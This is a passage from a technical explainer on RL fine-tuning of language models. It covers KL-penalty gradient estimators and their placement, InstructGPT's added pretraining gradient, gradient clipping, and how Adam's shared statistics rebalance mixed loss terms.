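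For the ordinary gradient, noise and aggressiveness are closely related, because

$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat g\|^2=\|\nabla J\|^2+\mathbb{E}\|\hat g-\nabla J\|^2.$$

A baseline that adds no bias doesn't change the first term on the right, so it can reduce the variance only by making the updates smaller on average. Huang and colleagues derive how much reducing the variance helps when the objective is smooth and training uses plain gradient steps. At the best learning rate, the guaranteed progress per step is proportional to $\|\nabla J\|^4/(\|\nabla J\|^2+V)$, where $V$ is the variance of the batch gradient. When the error is seven times as long as the true gradient, $V$ is about 50 times $\|\nabla J\|^2$, and halving $V$ would nearly double the guaranteed progress. Huang and colleagues used plain gradient steps in their own runs, but Li, Xu and colleagues used AdamW, which rescales each weight's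 update by its recent gradients, so the guarantee does not cover their runs.

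## The KL penalty and its gradient estimators

The KL penalty is also an average over responses that the policy samples, so training code has to estimate its gradient too. Written out, the penalty has two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\big].$$

The first part of the penalty is a likelihood loss on the policy's own samples, computed with the frozen reference model's probabilities. It is low when the reference model gives those samples high probability. The second part is minus the policy's entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability across responses. Without this second part, the policy could minimise the penalty by always producing the reference model's most probable response.

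The forward KL is simpler to differentiate because the reference model's samples do not depend on the weights being trained. Its gradient is $-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)]$, the gradient of an ordinary likelihood loss on text from the reference model. The reverse KL needs the score-function estimator. A common implementation of the reverse penalty produces the forward gradient instead.

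### Penalising the reward or the loss

Let $k$ be an estimate of the KL divergence computed from one sampled response. By the product rule, the gradient of its average is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[k]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta k\big]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[k\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\big].$$

The first term arises because the formula for $k$ contains the weights, and the second because the weights affect which responses the policy samples.

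An implementation can subtract $\beta k$ from the reward, as InstructGPT's did. $k$ is then a constant during differentiation, so the gradient estimate includes only the second term. An implementation can also add $\beta k$ to the loss and differentiate it, a practice that GRPO made popular. Automatic differentiation holds the sampled response fixed, so this estimate includes only the first term. Whether either placement gives the correct gradient depends on the formula for $k$.

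### Three estimates of the divergence

A blog post by John Schulman popularised three formulas. With $w=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)/\pi_\theta(y|x)$, they are

$$k_1=-\log w,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log w)^2,\qquad k_3=w-1-\log w.$$

The average of $k_1$ is the KL divergence by definition, but individual values can be negative. $k_3$ adds $w-1$ to $k_1$, and this term averages to zero over the policy's samples, so $k_3$ is also unbiased. Neither $k_3$ nor $k_2$ can be negative, but the average of $k_2$ is only approximately the KL divergence.

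When the two models are close, $k_3$ is far more precise than $k_1$. Suppose the policy gives response A a probability of 0.5, the reference model gives it 0.45, and B is the only alternative. The true divergence is 0.0050. A single-sample estimate has a standard deviation of 0.10 with $k_1$, twenty times the true value, and 0.0003 with $k_3$. The average of $k_2$ is only 0.4% above the true value.

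The advantage disappears when the models are far apart. If the policy gives A a probability of 0.9 and the reference model gives it 0.1, the true divergence is 1.76. The standard deviations of $k_1$ and $k_3$ are 1.32 and 1.35. The value of $k_2$ is 2.41 on every sample.

For whole responses, $k_3$ can be much worse than $k_1$, because $w$ becomes enormous for a response that the policy has made rare. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) measured this in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, using GPT-2, a small model, trained with DPO to write positive film reviews. Averaged over 512 prompts with one sample per prompt, $k_1$ gave 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.16, and $k_3$ gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. Since $k_3$ is unbiased in theory, they attribute its low average to numerical instability. GRPO computes $k_3$ separately for each token, where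 ratios are less extreme.

### The gradients of the three estimates

An accurate estimate of the divergence need not have an accurate gradient. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, worked out what happens when code adds each formula to the loss and differentiates it. Since $\nabla w=-w\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, the gradients for one sample are

$$\nabla k_1=\nabla\log\pi_\theta,\qquad \nabla k_2=\log\tfrac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta,\qquad \nabla k_3=(1-w)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta.$$

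The average of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ over the policy's samples is zero, so $k_1$ in the loss applies no penalty on average and only adds noise. $k_2$ gives exactly the reverse-KL gradient, even though its value is biased. For $k_3$, the average reduces to $-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[w\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta]$. Multiplying by $w$ turns an average over the policy's samples into one over the reference model's, so the result is $-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\nabla\log\pi_\theta]$, the forward-KL gradient. (Tang and Munos call this direction the "reverse" KL.)

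The example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 shows how large the differences are. As before, a single logit $z$ sets the policy's probability of A. A positive gradient means the penalty lowers this probability towards the reference model's. The true gradient is 0.396.

| Estimate and placement | Average gradient | Standard deviation, one sample |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | 0.396 | 0.53 |
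| $k_1$ in the loss | 0 | 0.30 |
| $k_2$ in the loss | 0.396 | 0.53 |
| $k_3$ in the reward | −0.404 | 1.61 |
| $k_3$ in the loss | 0.8 | 2.13 |

Placing $k_1$ in the reward gives the correct gradient because the omitted term averages zero. In this case, $k_3$ in the reward gives a gradient with the wrong sign, which pushes the policy further from the reference model. The gradients from placing $k_3$ in the reward and in the loss must sum to the true gradient, so $k_3$ in the reward gives the reverse-KL gradient minus the forward-KL gradient. These two gradients nearly cancel when the policy is close to the reference model, leaving hardly any penalty.

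Tang and Munos call the regularising effect of $k_3$ in the loss incidental. Multiplying the added term $w-1$ by any constant $c$ leaves the value unbiased but multiplies the gradient by $c$, so the penalty's strength comes entirely from a term meant to reduce noise in the value.

The forward and reverse KL penalties both pull the policy towards the reference model, but they lead to different optimal policies when there is a reward to maximise. The optimal policy under the reverse KL, given earlier, is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$. Under the forward KL, it is $\beta\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/(\nu-r)$, where the constant $\nu$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

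In the earlier example, the flawed reward gave its highest score to the rarest and worst response. At $\beta=0.1$, the two penalties give similar policies, with a probability of about 4% on that response. At $\beta=0.01$, the probability is 23% with the reverse penalty and 73% with the forward penalty. The forward KL increases only slightly when a rare response becomes common, as long as the common responses keep a moderate share.

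Tang and Munos tested this with 100 possible responses, random rewards and, by default, four samples per gradient. With the correct gradient, using more samples brought the final policy closer to the intended one. With $k_3$ in the loss, the policy levelled off further from the intended one, near the forward-KL solution. When they removed the reward and only minimised the divergence, the divergence grew with $k_1$ in the loss, as one would expect from random drift. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) made a related comparison in diffusion language models and found that training was stable only with $k_2$.

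### The effect of a token on later tokens

So far $y$ has been a whole response. In practice, code usually computes $k$ for each token and adds up the results. Write $\delta_t$ for the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ of token $t$ given the text before it, and $s_t$ for the gradient of that token's log-probability. The full reverse-KL gradient and the gradient from a token-level loss, even one that uses $k_2$, are

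$$\text{full: }\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\Big(\sum_{u\ge t}\delta_u\Big)s_t\Big],\qquad\text{token-level: }\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\delta_t\,s_t\Big].$$

The token-level loss treats the preceding text as fixed, so its gradient leaves out how the choice of a token changes the divergence at later tokens. Suppose the first word is either X or Y, and both models give each word probability 0.5. After X the models' distributions are identical, and after Y their divergence is 2. The token-level gradient for the first word is zero, because both models give that word the same distribution. The true gradient with respect to the logit of Y is $0.5\times0.5\times2=0.5$, so minimizing the divergence makes Y less likely.

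Subtracting the sum of $k_1$ over the response from the reward includes these later effects. The simplest version multiplies the whole sum by the gradient of the whole response's log-probability, and Tang and Munos give two ways to reduce its noise. The cumulative estimate drops the log-ratios of tokens before $t$, as in the full formula above. These log-ratios depend only on the preceding text, so they act as a baseline. The leave-one-out estimate applies RLOO's baseline to the penalty by subtracting the average total log-ratio of the other responses from each response's own total, $D_i=\sum_t\delta_{i,t}$. RLOO does this without extra code if the penalty is already part of the reward.

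Tang and Munos found that the choice of gradient estimator mattered little when the policy stayed near the reference model. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 7,500 mathematics problems. At $\beta=0.001$, using $k_3$ in the loss gave about the same reward at the same divergence as using the correct gradient. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model only to match a 70-billion-parameter reference model, so the divergence was large at the start. The token-level loss with $k_3$ made little progress. The correct token-level gradient did better, the full gradient was faster still, and both noise reductions improved on the full gradient.

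Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, argue for token-level penalties anyway when responses contain long reasoning, because the full gradient attributes to each token all the divergence that follows it, which may span thousands of tokens. As evidence, they compare methods on question answering with a search engine. WARP, which uses a full-response penalty, averaged 10.6%, while GRPO averaged 31.2%. WARP differs from GRPO in more than the penalty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect.

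### Training results for the two placements

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared $k_1$ and $k_3$ in both placements. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same kind of mathematics problems, using RLOO with five responses per prompt and $\beta$ values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. All responses came from the current policy.

Putting $k_3$ in the reward caused partial or complete collapse at every $\beta$ in both models. Putting $k_1$ in the loss destabilised Llama at every $\beta$ except 0.1, and Qwen at some values, including 1. Its average gradient is zero, so it should have matched training without a penalty, and Shah and colleagues suggest that the added variance caused the instability. Training was stable with $k_1$ in the reward and with $k_3$ in the loss.

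Of these two, $k_1$ in the reward produced the better models. At $\beta=0.05$, its average relative advantage for Qwen was 6.2% on two mathematics tests and 19.1% on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, the advantage was 15.9% in mathematics and 3.7% in the sciences. Putting the penalty in both the reward and the loss gives the correct gradient for either formula, and in another run with Qwen, both versions of this beat $k_3$ in the loss.

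The results fit the theory, but they don't show that bias caused the whole difference. The same $\beta$ gives the two methods penalties of different strength: in the two-response example, using $k_3$ in the loss produces a gradient twice as large as the true one. Both methods performed better as $\beta$ fell, and 0.05 was the lowest value tested, so each might do best at a smaller $\beta$, where the gap could be narrower. Shah and colleagues also measured entropy and forward KL during training and found that neither directly explained the difference.

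Putting the penalty in the reward can fail with GRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, report that it collapsed on all three Qwen3 models they tried. They point out that the penalty changes the group's mean and standard deviation and so alters the objective. The effect is easiest to see when every response in a group is correct. The penalties are then the only source of differences, and the division cancels $\beta$:

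$$A_i=\frac{-\beta(D_i-\bar D)}{\beta\,\sigma_D}=-\frac{D_i-\bar D}{\sigma_D}.$$

The penalty produces a full-sized update no matter how small $\beta$ is. RLOO does not divide by the standard deviation, which may be why the same placement was stable for Shah and colleagues.

Yao and colleagues instead compute the GRPO advantage from the reward alone and then subtract $\beta\sum_{u\ge t}\delta_u$ from each token's advantage. This restores the effect on later tokens and leaves the group's statistics unchanged. The table gives the percentage of problems from two mathematics competitions that each model solved at least once in 16 attempts.

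| Model | Test | No penalty | Penalty in the loss | Correction by Yao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | AIME 2024 | 25.8 | 27.2 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | AIME 2025 | 16.8 | 18.3 | 20.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2024 | 29.4 | 46.5 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2025 | 34.2 | 50.9 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | AIME 2024 | 53.1 | 51.3 | 63.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | AIME 2025 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 45.2 |

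A more complete gradient did not reliably give a better model. The correction was clearly best for the largest model, but the token-level loss was better for the 4-billion-parameter one.

### Averaging over the vocabulary

All the estimates above use only the sampled token at each position. But each model computes probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which is enough to calculate the exact divergence $D_t$ between the two models' next-token distributions. Amini and colleagues use the sum of $D_t$ over a sampled response as their estimate. Replacing a random quantity with its average given the preceding text is a standard technique called Rao–Blackwellisation, which keeps the estimate unbiased and never increases its variance. The estimate also can't be negative.

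The corresponding gradient estimate is

$$\sum_t\Big(\nabla_\theta D_t+D_t\sum_{u<t}s_u\Big).$$

The first term adjusts the next-token probabilities, and the second accounts for the earlier tokens that led to this position. Even with the exact $D_t$, differentiating without the second term misses the effect on later tokens.

In the film-review experiment, the new estimate of the divergence had a standard deviation of 0.11, against 0.16 for $k_1$, or about half the variance. Amini and colleagues then ran RL five times with each of the two corresponding gradient estimates. Rewards and divergences varied widely between runs with the $k_1$ version and much less with the new one. They also trained 18 models with each estimate, at values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.1, and looked for the models that no other model beat on both reward and divergence. Of these, 76% were trained with the new estimate.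 The new estimate doesn't remove the noise that comes from sampling text from the policy, and GPT-2 writing short reviews is an easy case compared with long reasoning.

Storing a probability for every possible token takes a lot of memory because typical vocabularies, according to Zhang and Ba, have 130,000 to 260,000 tokens. They calculate the exact contribution of the $k$ most probable tokens to the token-level penalty and sample one of the others to estimate the rest. A further term corrects the gradient, so this estimate is unbiased for any $k$.

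They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the search task with $k=32$, and replaced the frozen reference model with a moving average of the policy's own weights. Average accuracy on seven question sets was 34.8% with sampled $k_3$, 36.4% with the new reverse-KL estimate and 42.3% with a forward-KL version. Leaving out the correction term raised the reverse-KL result to 42.5%. This omission biases the gradient, which shifts probability from the most likely tokens to the rest, much as an entropy bonus does. The unbiased reverse-KL gradient did worse than these two alternatives, presumably because more varied sampling helps on this task. Yao and colleagues, however, found that reverse KL beat forward KL in mathematics with Qwen3-1.7B.

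### Samples from an older policy

When responses come from an older policy, even $k_1$ in the reward gives a biased gradient unless importance ratios correct it, and the ratio for a whole response is very noisy. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3.2 model (2025) applies the correction token by token. It multiplies $k_3$ by the token's importance ratio $\rho_t$ and differentiates the product, $\rho_t\,(w_t-1-\log w_t)$, where $w_t$ is $w$ computed for that token. Its average over tokens from the old policy is the current policy's divergence at that position. The old policy doesn't depend on $\theta$, so differentiating the product gives the correct gradient of that divergence.

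The correction matters even when the policy has not changed since sampling. The ratio is then 1, but its gradient is nonzero and supplies the missing term $k_3\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. In the two-response example, this adds −0.404 to 0.8 and recovers 0.396. Zhang and Ba make two separate corrections. They multiply $k_3$ by $\pi_\theta$ divided by a constant copy of itself, which corrects the direction of the KL, and then weight the result by the importance ratio, held constant, to correct for old samples. Both versions work token by token, so they still leave out the effect on later tokens.

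Shah and colleagues tested uncorrected penalties in asynchronous training, where the policy keeps updating while other machines generate responses. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, with $\beta=0.005$ and three limits on how old the samples could be. Training was stable with $k_1$ in the reward and with $k_3$ in the loss. It was unstable with $k_1$ in the loss, with $k_3$ in the reward and with no penalty. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern in mathematics, and $k_1$ in the reward again gave the better final model. All four gradients were biased here, so a lack of bias can't explain why training was stable with two of them.

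### Setting the coefficient

Most of these experiments fix $\beta$ in advance, at values from 0.001 to 1. A good value depends on the scale of the reward, because the best policy depends only on $r/\beta$. A good $\beta$, like a good $\lambda$, also depends on whether the code sums or averages over tokens.

Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, instead chose a target for the divergence and let a controller adjust $\beta$ after each update:

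$$e=\mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{measured}}-\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\Big),\qquad \beta\leftarrow\beta\,(1+0.1\,e).$$

If the target is 6 and the measured divergence is 9, the relative error is 0.5, which the clip reduces to 0.2, so $\beta$ rises by 2%. At this maximum rate, $\beta$ takes 35 updates to double. The slow response keeps one noisy measurement from changing the penalty much, but it also keeps the controller from stopping a sudden jump in the divergence. The controller uses the value of the KL estimate, not its gradient, so $k_2$ would steer it towards the wrong divergence even though the gradient of $k_2$ is right.

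In a mixed objective, the controller also reacts to the likelihood term. If demonstrations in $F$ differ from what the reference model would produce, training on them raises the divergence. The controller then raises $\beta$, which counteracts that training even though $\lambda$ has not changed.

### Training without a penalty

The penalty requires a second model in memory and an extra pass over every response. Shah and colleagues cite DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, for the argument that dropping the penalty saves memory and lets the policy explore further from its starting point. The argument is strongest for verifiable rewards, which are harder to exploit than a reward model's scores. Shah and colleagues' own results partly support dropping the penalty. A higher $\beta$ lowered performance in mathematics, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct was best at predicting the inputs and outputs of code when trained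 with no penalty. In experiments by Yao and colleagues, the largest model also did slightly better without a penalty than with one in the loss.

But the 4-billion-parameter model in the same experiments scored 17 points higher on each AIME set with a penalty in the loss than without one. Zhang and Ba needed a small positive $\beta$ to prevent collapse when training all of a model's weights. Shah and colleagues found that asynchronous training was unstable without a penalty. They add that periodically resetting the reference model to the current policy can close the gap between training with and without a penalty.

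The moving average used by Zhang and Ba resets the reference gradually. It raised GRPO's average on the search task from 31.2% to 34.8%. A moving reference limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it eventually goes, so it protects less against a flawed reward than a frozen reference does. If a mixed objective drops the KL penalty, only the likelihood term can keep the policy near its earlier behaviour, and that term acts directly only on the text in $F$.

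## InstructGPT: pretraining gradients added to reward gradients

InstructGPT's developers kept the KL penalty and added a likelihood loss on pretraining text, with a coefficient of 27.8. Google had combined reward and likelihood gradients in a translation system six years earlier, with a likelihood coefficient of 0.017. The reward still shaped the policy in both systems, so the coefficient alone doesn't show which term is stronger.

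### A precursor in machine translation

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a model that Google first trained by likelihood on pairs of sentences until it converged. A second stage then maximised

$$\lambda\sum_i\log\pi_\theta(y_i^*|x_i)+\sum_i\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(y,y_i^*)\big],$$

where $y_i^*$ is a human translation of sentence $x_i$. The reward $r$ counts the sequences of one to four tokens that the model's translation shares with the human one, and takes the lower of precision and recall, so it lies between 0 and 1. The baseline was the mean reward of 15 sampled translations. Google's researchers added the likelihood term to stabilise training.

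The second stage raised the average score of eight English-to-French models on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, from 38.95 to 39.92. The English-to-German score fell from 24.67 to 24.60. Human raters saw no benefit on 500 sentences, giving the combined French models an average of 4.46 out of 6 before the second stage and 4.44 after it. Google left the stage out of its experiments on production data.

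These figures compare the whole second stage with no second stage, so they don't isolate the effect of the likelihood term. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2018) still described the stabilising effect as an assumption. It weights the likelihood loss by $\mu$ and the reward loss by $1-\mu$. The ratio of likelihood weight to reward weight is $\mu/(1-\mu)$, so Google's $\lambda$ of 0.017 corresponds to a $\mu$ of 1.7%.

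### How InstructGPT combined the terms

Ouyang and colleagues call the model trained with the pretraining term PPO-ptx and the one trained without it PPO. Both start from GPT-3 fine-tuned for two passes over human demonstrations, with 10% pretraining text mixed in. The KL coefficient $\beta$ is 0.02.

The policy generates 512 responses at a time, and the training code splits them into eight minibatches of 64 and uses each minibatch once. For each minibatch, the code computes the PPO gradient and the gradient of the log-probability of documents drawn at random from GPT-3's pretraining data. It multiplies the pretraining gradient by 27.8 and adds both gradients into the same buffer. Training uses eight pretraining examples for every response, or 512 per minibatch if they are evenly spread. A run of 256,000 responses makes about 4,000 updates and uses about two million pretraining examples.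 Adding the pretraining gradient doubles the training time.

The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, with worked examples in the prompt.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reasoning about passages (F1) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| QuAC, questions in a dialogue (F1) | 45.4 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
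| HellaSwag, choosing a continuation (%) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The pretraining term recovered all of the loss on three of these benchmarks and about three-quarters of it on translation and on DROP with examples in the prompt. It helped much less on DROP without examples, where GPT-3 scored 27.5, PPO 13.1 and PPO-ptx 15.2. A model trained only on demonstrations scored 15.8 on the same test, so most of that loss probably came from the demonstrations and not from RL.

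The term also pulled the policy back towards GPT-3 where GPT-3 performed worse than the PPO policy. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the smallest GPT-3 model gave true and informative answers 19% of the time in the question-and-answer format. PPO raised this to 52%, but PPO-ptx reached only 29%. At 175 billion parameters, the figures for GPT-3, PPO and PPO-ptx were 25%, 75% and 69%. The same coefficient undid most of the gain in the smallest model and little of it in the largest, although the pattern was less regular with other prompt formats.

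### The coefficient and the KL penalty

Ouyang and colleagues tried a range of coefficients on their 1.3-billion-parameter model. Values of 20 or more reversed the performance declines on DROP and SQuAD. Higher values also lowered the reward on held-out prompts, but the reduction was small at a well-chosen value, and human ratings hardly changed. They found that 27.8 worked well at every model size.

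The InstructGPT paper also tested whether a stronger KL penalty could replace the pretraining term. It removed that term, used the original GPT-3 as the reference model and raised $\beta$ as far as 2.0, a hundred times its usual value. The model never fully recovered on DROP or SQuAD, and the reward on held-out prompts fell sharply.

The prompts in $D$ came from OpenAI's customers. A policy can stay close to GPT-3 on those prompts and still get worse at translating French news. Pretraining text covers far more subjects and formats, and Ouyang and colleagues also conclude that the distribution of the pretraining data is critical to fixing such regressions.

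The KL penalty was still needed with the pretraining term in place. Human ratings were poor when the penalty's coefficient $\beta$ was 0 or 2, and best when it was about 0.01 to 0.02. A fixed pretraining coefficient also did not preserve benchmark performance indefinitely. When Ouyang and colleagues doubled the length of training, the 1.3-billion-parameter model began above GPT-3 on DROP and SQuAD and ended slightly below it.

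### Why a coefficient of 27.8 need not dominate

Ouyang and colleagues do not report the sizes of the two gradients, so we can only infer why the reward term stayed effective despite such a large multiplier. The main reason is probably that the multiplier applies to an average gradient that starts close to zero. In the two-response example, the likelihood gradient was large because the policy gave the demonstration a low probability. InstructGPT's policy had already learned from pretraining text. One document might still raise a weight and another lower it, but these effects largely cancel over many documents.

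A simple model with one weight shows what happens next. Suppose the weight $w$ starts at 0, where the pretraining loss is lowest, and the loss rises as $\tfrac12hw^2$. Suppose also that the reward gradient is a constant $a$. The combined gradient is

$$a-\lambda hw,$$

which equals $a$ at the start, whatever the value of $\lambda$. As $w$ moves, the likelihood term grows, until the two terms cancel at $w=a/(\lambda h)$. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 27.8 makes the weight stop after 1/27.8 of the distance. But if a weight has little effect on pretraining text, $h$ is close to zero and the reward can still move it a long way. The reward on held-out prompts would fall only slightly if much of what the reward teaches depends on directions of this kind.

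The coefficient also depends on the units of both terms. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) describes how OpenAI's 2019 code rescaled the reward model's scores to have mean 0 and variance 1. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that human demonstrations averaged 0, but they do not mention rescaling them. If every score and $\beta$ were doubled, $\lambda$ would also have to double to keep the same balance.

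The size of the coefficient also depends on whether log-probabilities are summed or averaged over tokens. For a document of 2,000 tokens, a coefficient of 27.8 on the average equals 0.014 on the sum, which is close to Google's 0.017. Ouyang and colleagues write their objective with the log-probability of the whole document but don't specify whether their code sums or averages it, and the code may average the PPO loss too. The 1,600-fold gap between the two systems' coefficients could therefore come largely from different conventions for summing and averaging.

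A gradient that averages close to zero can still be noisy from batch to batch. The coefficient multiplies the standard deviation of the pretraining gradient by 27.8, while using eight times as many examples divides it by $\sqrt8$, or about 2.8. Ouyang and colleagues kept the coefficient constant and tested other ratios of pretraining examples to responses. With four examples per response, the loss on pretraining text often rose throughout training. With 32, preliminary runs got better human ratings but took several times as long. They attribute the benefit of more examples to better gradient estimates. This explanation assumes the code averages over examples. If it sums them, a ratio of four also halves the weight of the pretraining term, which could explain the rising loss equally well.

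### Accumulating and clipping the gradients

The gradient buffer holds one number for each weight. Each backward pass adds its gradient to the numbers already there, and the code clears the buffer after every update. Running the passes one after another gives the same sum as running them together, but needs memory for only one batch's intermediate results at a time. OpenAI's 2019 code did not accumulate gradients and ran out of memory on a single GPU, so Hugging Face added accumulation when reproducing it.

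Gradient accumulation can accidentally change the balance between the reward and likelihood terms. Suppose the code processes 512 pretraining documents in eight passes of 64 and averages the loss within each pass. If it then adds the eight gradients without dividing by eight, the likelihood term is eight times too strong, as though $\lambda$ were 222.

Many training programs next limit the length of the summed gradient, a step called clipping by global norm. (This is separate from PPO's clipping of probability ratios.) If the length exceeds a threshold $c$, the code multiplies the whole gradient by

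$$\frac{c}{\|g_r+\lambda g_\ell\|},$$

where $g_r$ is the reward gradient and $g_\ell$ the likelihood gradient. Google's translation system used a threshold of 5.

Clipping the summed gradient shrinks both terms by the same factor, so it preserves their ratio within one update but changes how much each contributes over many updates. Suppose the clipping threshold is 5, the weighted likelihood gradient has length 3, and the reward gradient, at right angles to it, has length 4. The sum has length 5 and is not clipped. If an unusual batch then produces a reward gradient of length 40, clipping divides both terms by about 8, and the likelihood contribution falls from 3 to 0.37. Noise in the reward term therefore weakens the likelihood term even when the likelihood gradient is unchanged. Clipping each gradient before adding them would prevent this, but the code would need to keep the two gradients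 separate until they are clipped.

### How Adam changes the size of each step

Google's researchers used plain gradient steps in the second stage of training, so each weight moved in proportion to its clipped gradient. Ouyang and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that keeps two running averages for each weight. With $g$ as the summed gradient for one weight, the update is

$$m\leftarrow\beta_1m+(1-\beta_1)g,\qquad v\leftarrow\beta_2v+(1-\beta_2)g^2,\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,\frac{m}{\sqrt v+\epsilon}.$$

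The first average, $m$, is the momentum, and $\sqrt v$ is the running root mean square of the gradient. The learning rate is $\alpha$, and the tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Adam also corrects both averages for having started at zero, which matters only early in training. InstructGPT used $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.95$. (These are decay rates, unrelated to the KL coefficient.)

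*Adam* (2014) points out that multiplying every gradient by a constant $c$ multiplies $m$ by $c$ and $v$ by $c^2$, so the constant cancels in the update. Multiplying the whole loss by ten therefore hardly affects training with Adam, except through $\epsilon$ and clipping. Changing $\lambda$ does affect training, because it changes the size of one loss term relative to the other.

The size of the step depends on how noisy the gradient is. If a weight's gradient has mean $\bar g$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, its mean square is $\bar g^2+\sigma^2$. When momentum averages out the noise, the typical step in units of the learning rate is

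$$\frac{\bar g}{\sqrt{\bar g^2+\sigma^2}}.$$

This is close to 1 for a steady gradient and close to 0 for a noisy one. In *Dissecting Adam*, Balles and Hennig (2017) describe Adam as using the sign of the gradient to set each weight's direction and an estimate of the gradient's relative variance to set the step size. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025) describes Adam similarly, treating its averages as running estimates of the gradient's mean and variance.

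In a mixed objective, both terms share the same denominator. If a weight's likelihood gradient has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.1, that gradient alone moves the weight $0.1/\sqrt{0.01+0.01}=0.71$ units per step. Adding an independent reward gradient with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1 gives a sum with mean 0.2 and variance 1.01, so its root mean square is $\sqrt{0.04+1.01}=1.02$. The likelihood term then contributes only $0.1/1.02$, or about 0.10 units.

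| Gradients for one weight | Root mean square | Likelihood contribution | Reward contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood alone | 0.14 | 0.71 | none |
| Reward alone | 1.00 | none | 0.10 |
| Sum, $\lambda=1$ | 1.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Sum, $\lambda=1$, half the reward noise | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Sum, $\lambda=10$ | 1.79 | 0.56 | 0.06 |

Adding the noisy reward gradient reduces the likelihood term's contribution to each step by a factor of seven, whereas with plain gradient steps that contribution would not change. Halving the standard deviation of the reward gradient, for instance with a better baseline, nearly doubles the contribution of both terms.

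These contributions are long-run averages, and individual steps vary around them. Momentum with $\beta_1=0.9$ reduces the gradient's standard deviation to 23% of its original value. In the $\lambda=1$ case, that leaves a standard deviation of 0.23 and a mean of 0.2, so if the noise is roughly normal, about one step in five moves in the wrong direction.

For a single weight, the ratio of the two contributions equals the ratio of their mean gradients, because both have the same denominator. A higher learning rate would restore the likelihood term's speed on that weight. But the reward gradient is noisier for some weights than for others. The likelihood term moves weights with little reward noise at nearly full speed and weights with a lot of it slowly, so no single learning rate or $\lambda$ restores the update it would have produced alone.

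A rare large gradient can have a lasting effect too. If the same weight has been receiving only likelihood gradients and then gets a single reward gradient of 10, $v$ jumps from 0.02 to about 5, and the likelihood contribution drops from 0.71 to about 0.04. Since $v$ loses only 5% per step, the contribution is still below 0.2 after fifty steps, long after the spike has decayed from the momentum term. Clipping before Adam reduces this effect by limiting the size of the spike.

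The same mechanism can work in the other direction when $\lambda$ is large. Suppose the pretraining gradients for a parameter average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.1. A coefficient of 27.8 raises the standard deviation to 2.78, and the reward contribution falls from 0.10 to 0.03. Averaging over eight times as many documents raises the reward contribution to 0.07. If this account is right, the extra pretraining examples help the reward term as well as the likelihood term.

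Noise from the pretraining term may be one reason PPO-ptx tolerated higher learning rates. Ouyang and colleagues report that every PPO run without pretraining text diverged at learning rates above $8.05\times10^{-6}$, while runs with it were less sensitive to the learning rate. The noise would shorten the steps that the reward term causes, much as a lower learning rate would. The pull back towards the pretrained model could also have stabilised training, and the experiment does not separate these explanations.

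### Separate statistics for each term

In *AdaTask*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2022) studied shared optimiser statistics in networks that learn several tasks at once. They built two artificial regression tasks, A and B, and gave B coefficients about ten times as large in the part of the data that differed between the tasks. They trained one four-layer network on both with RMSProp, which divides by $\sqrt v$ as Adam does but has no momentum. When both losses had equal weight, task B accounted for more than 80% of the squared updates in almost every shared weight. The shared learning rate was very close to the one B would have had alone, which was too low for A.

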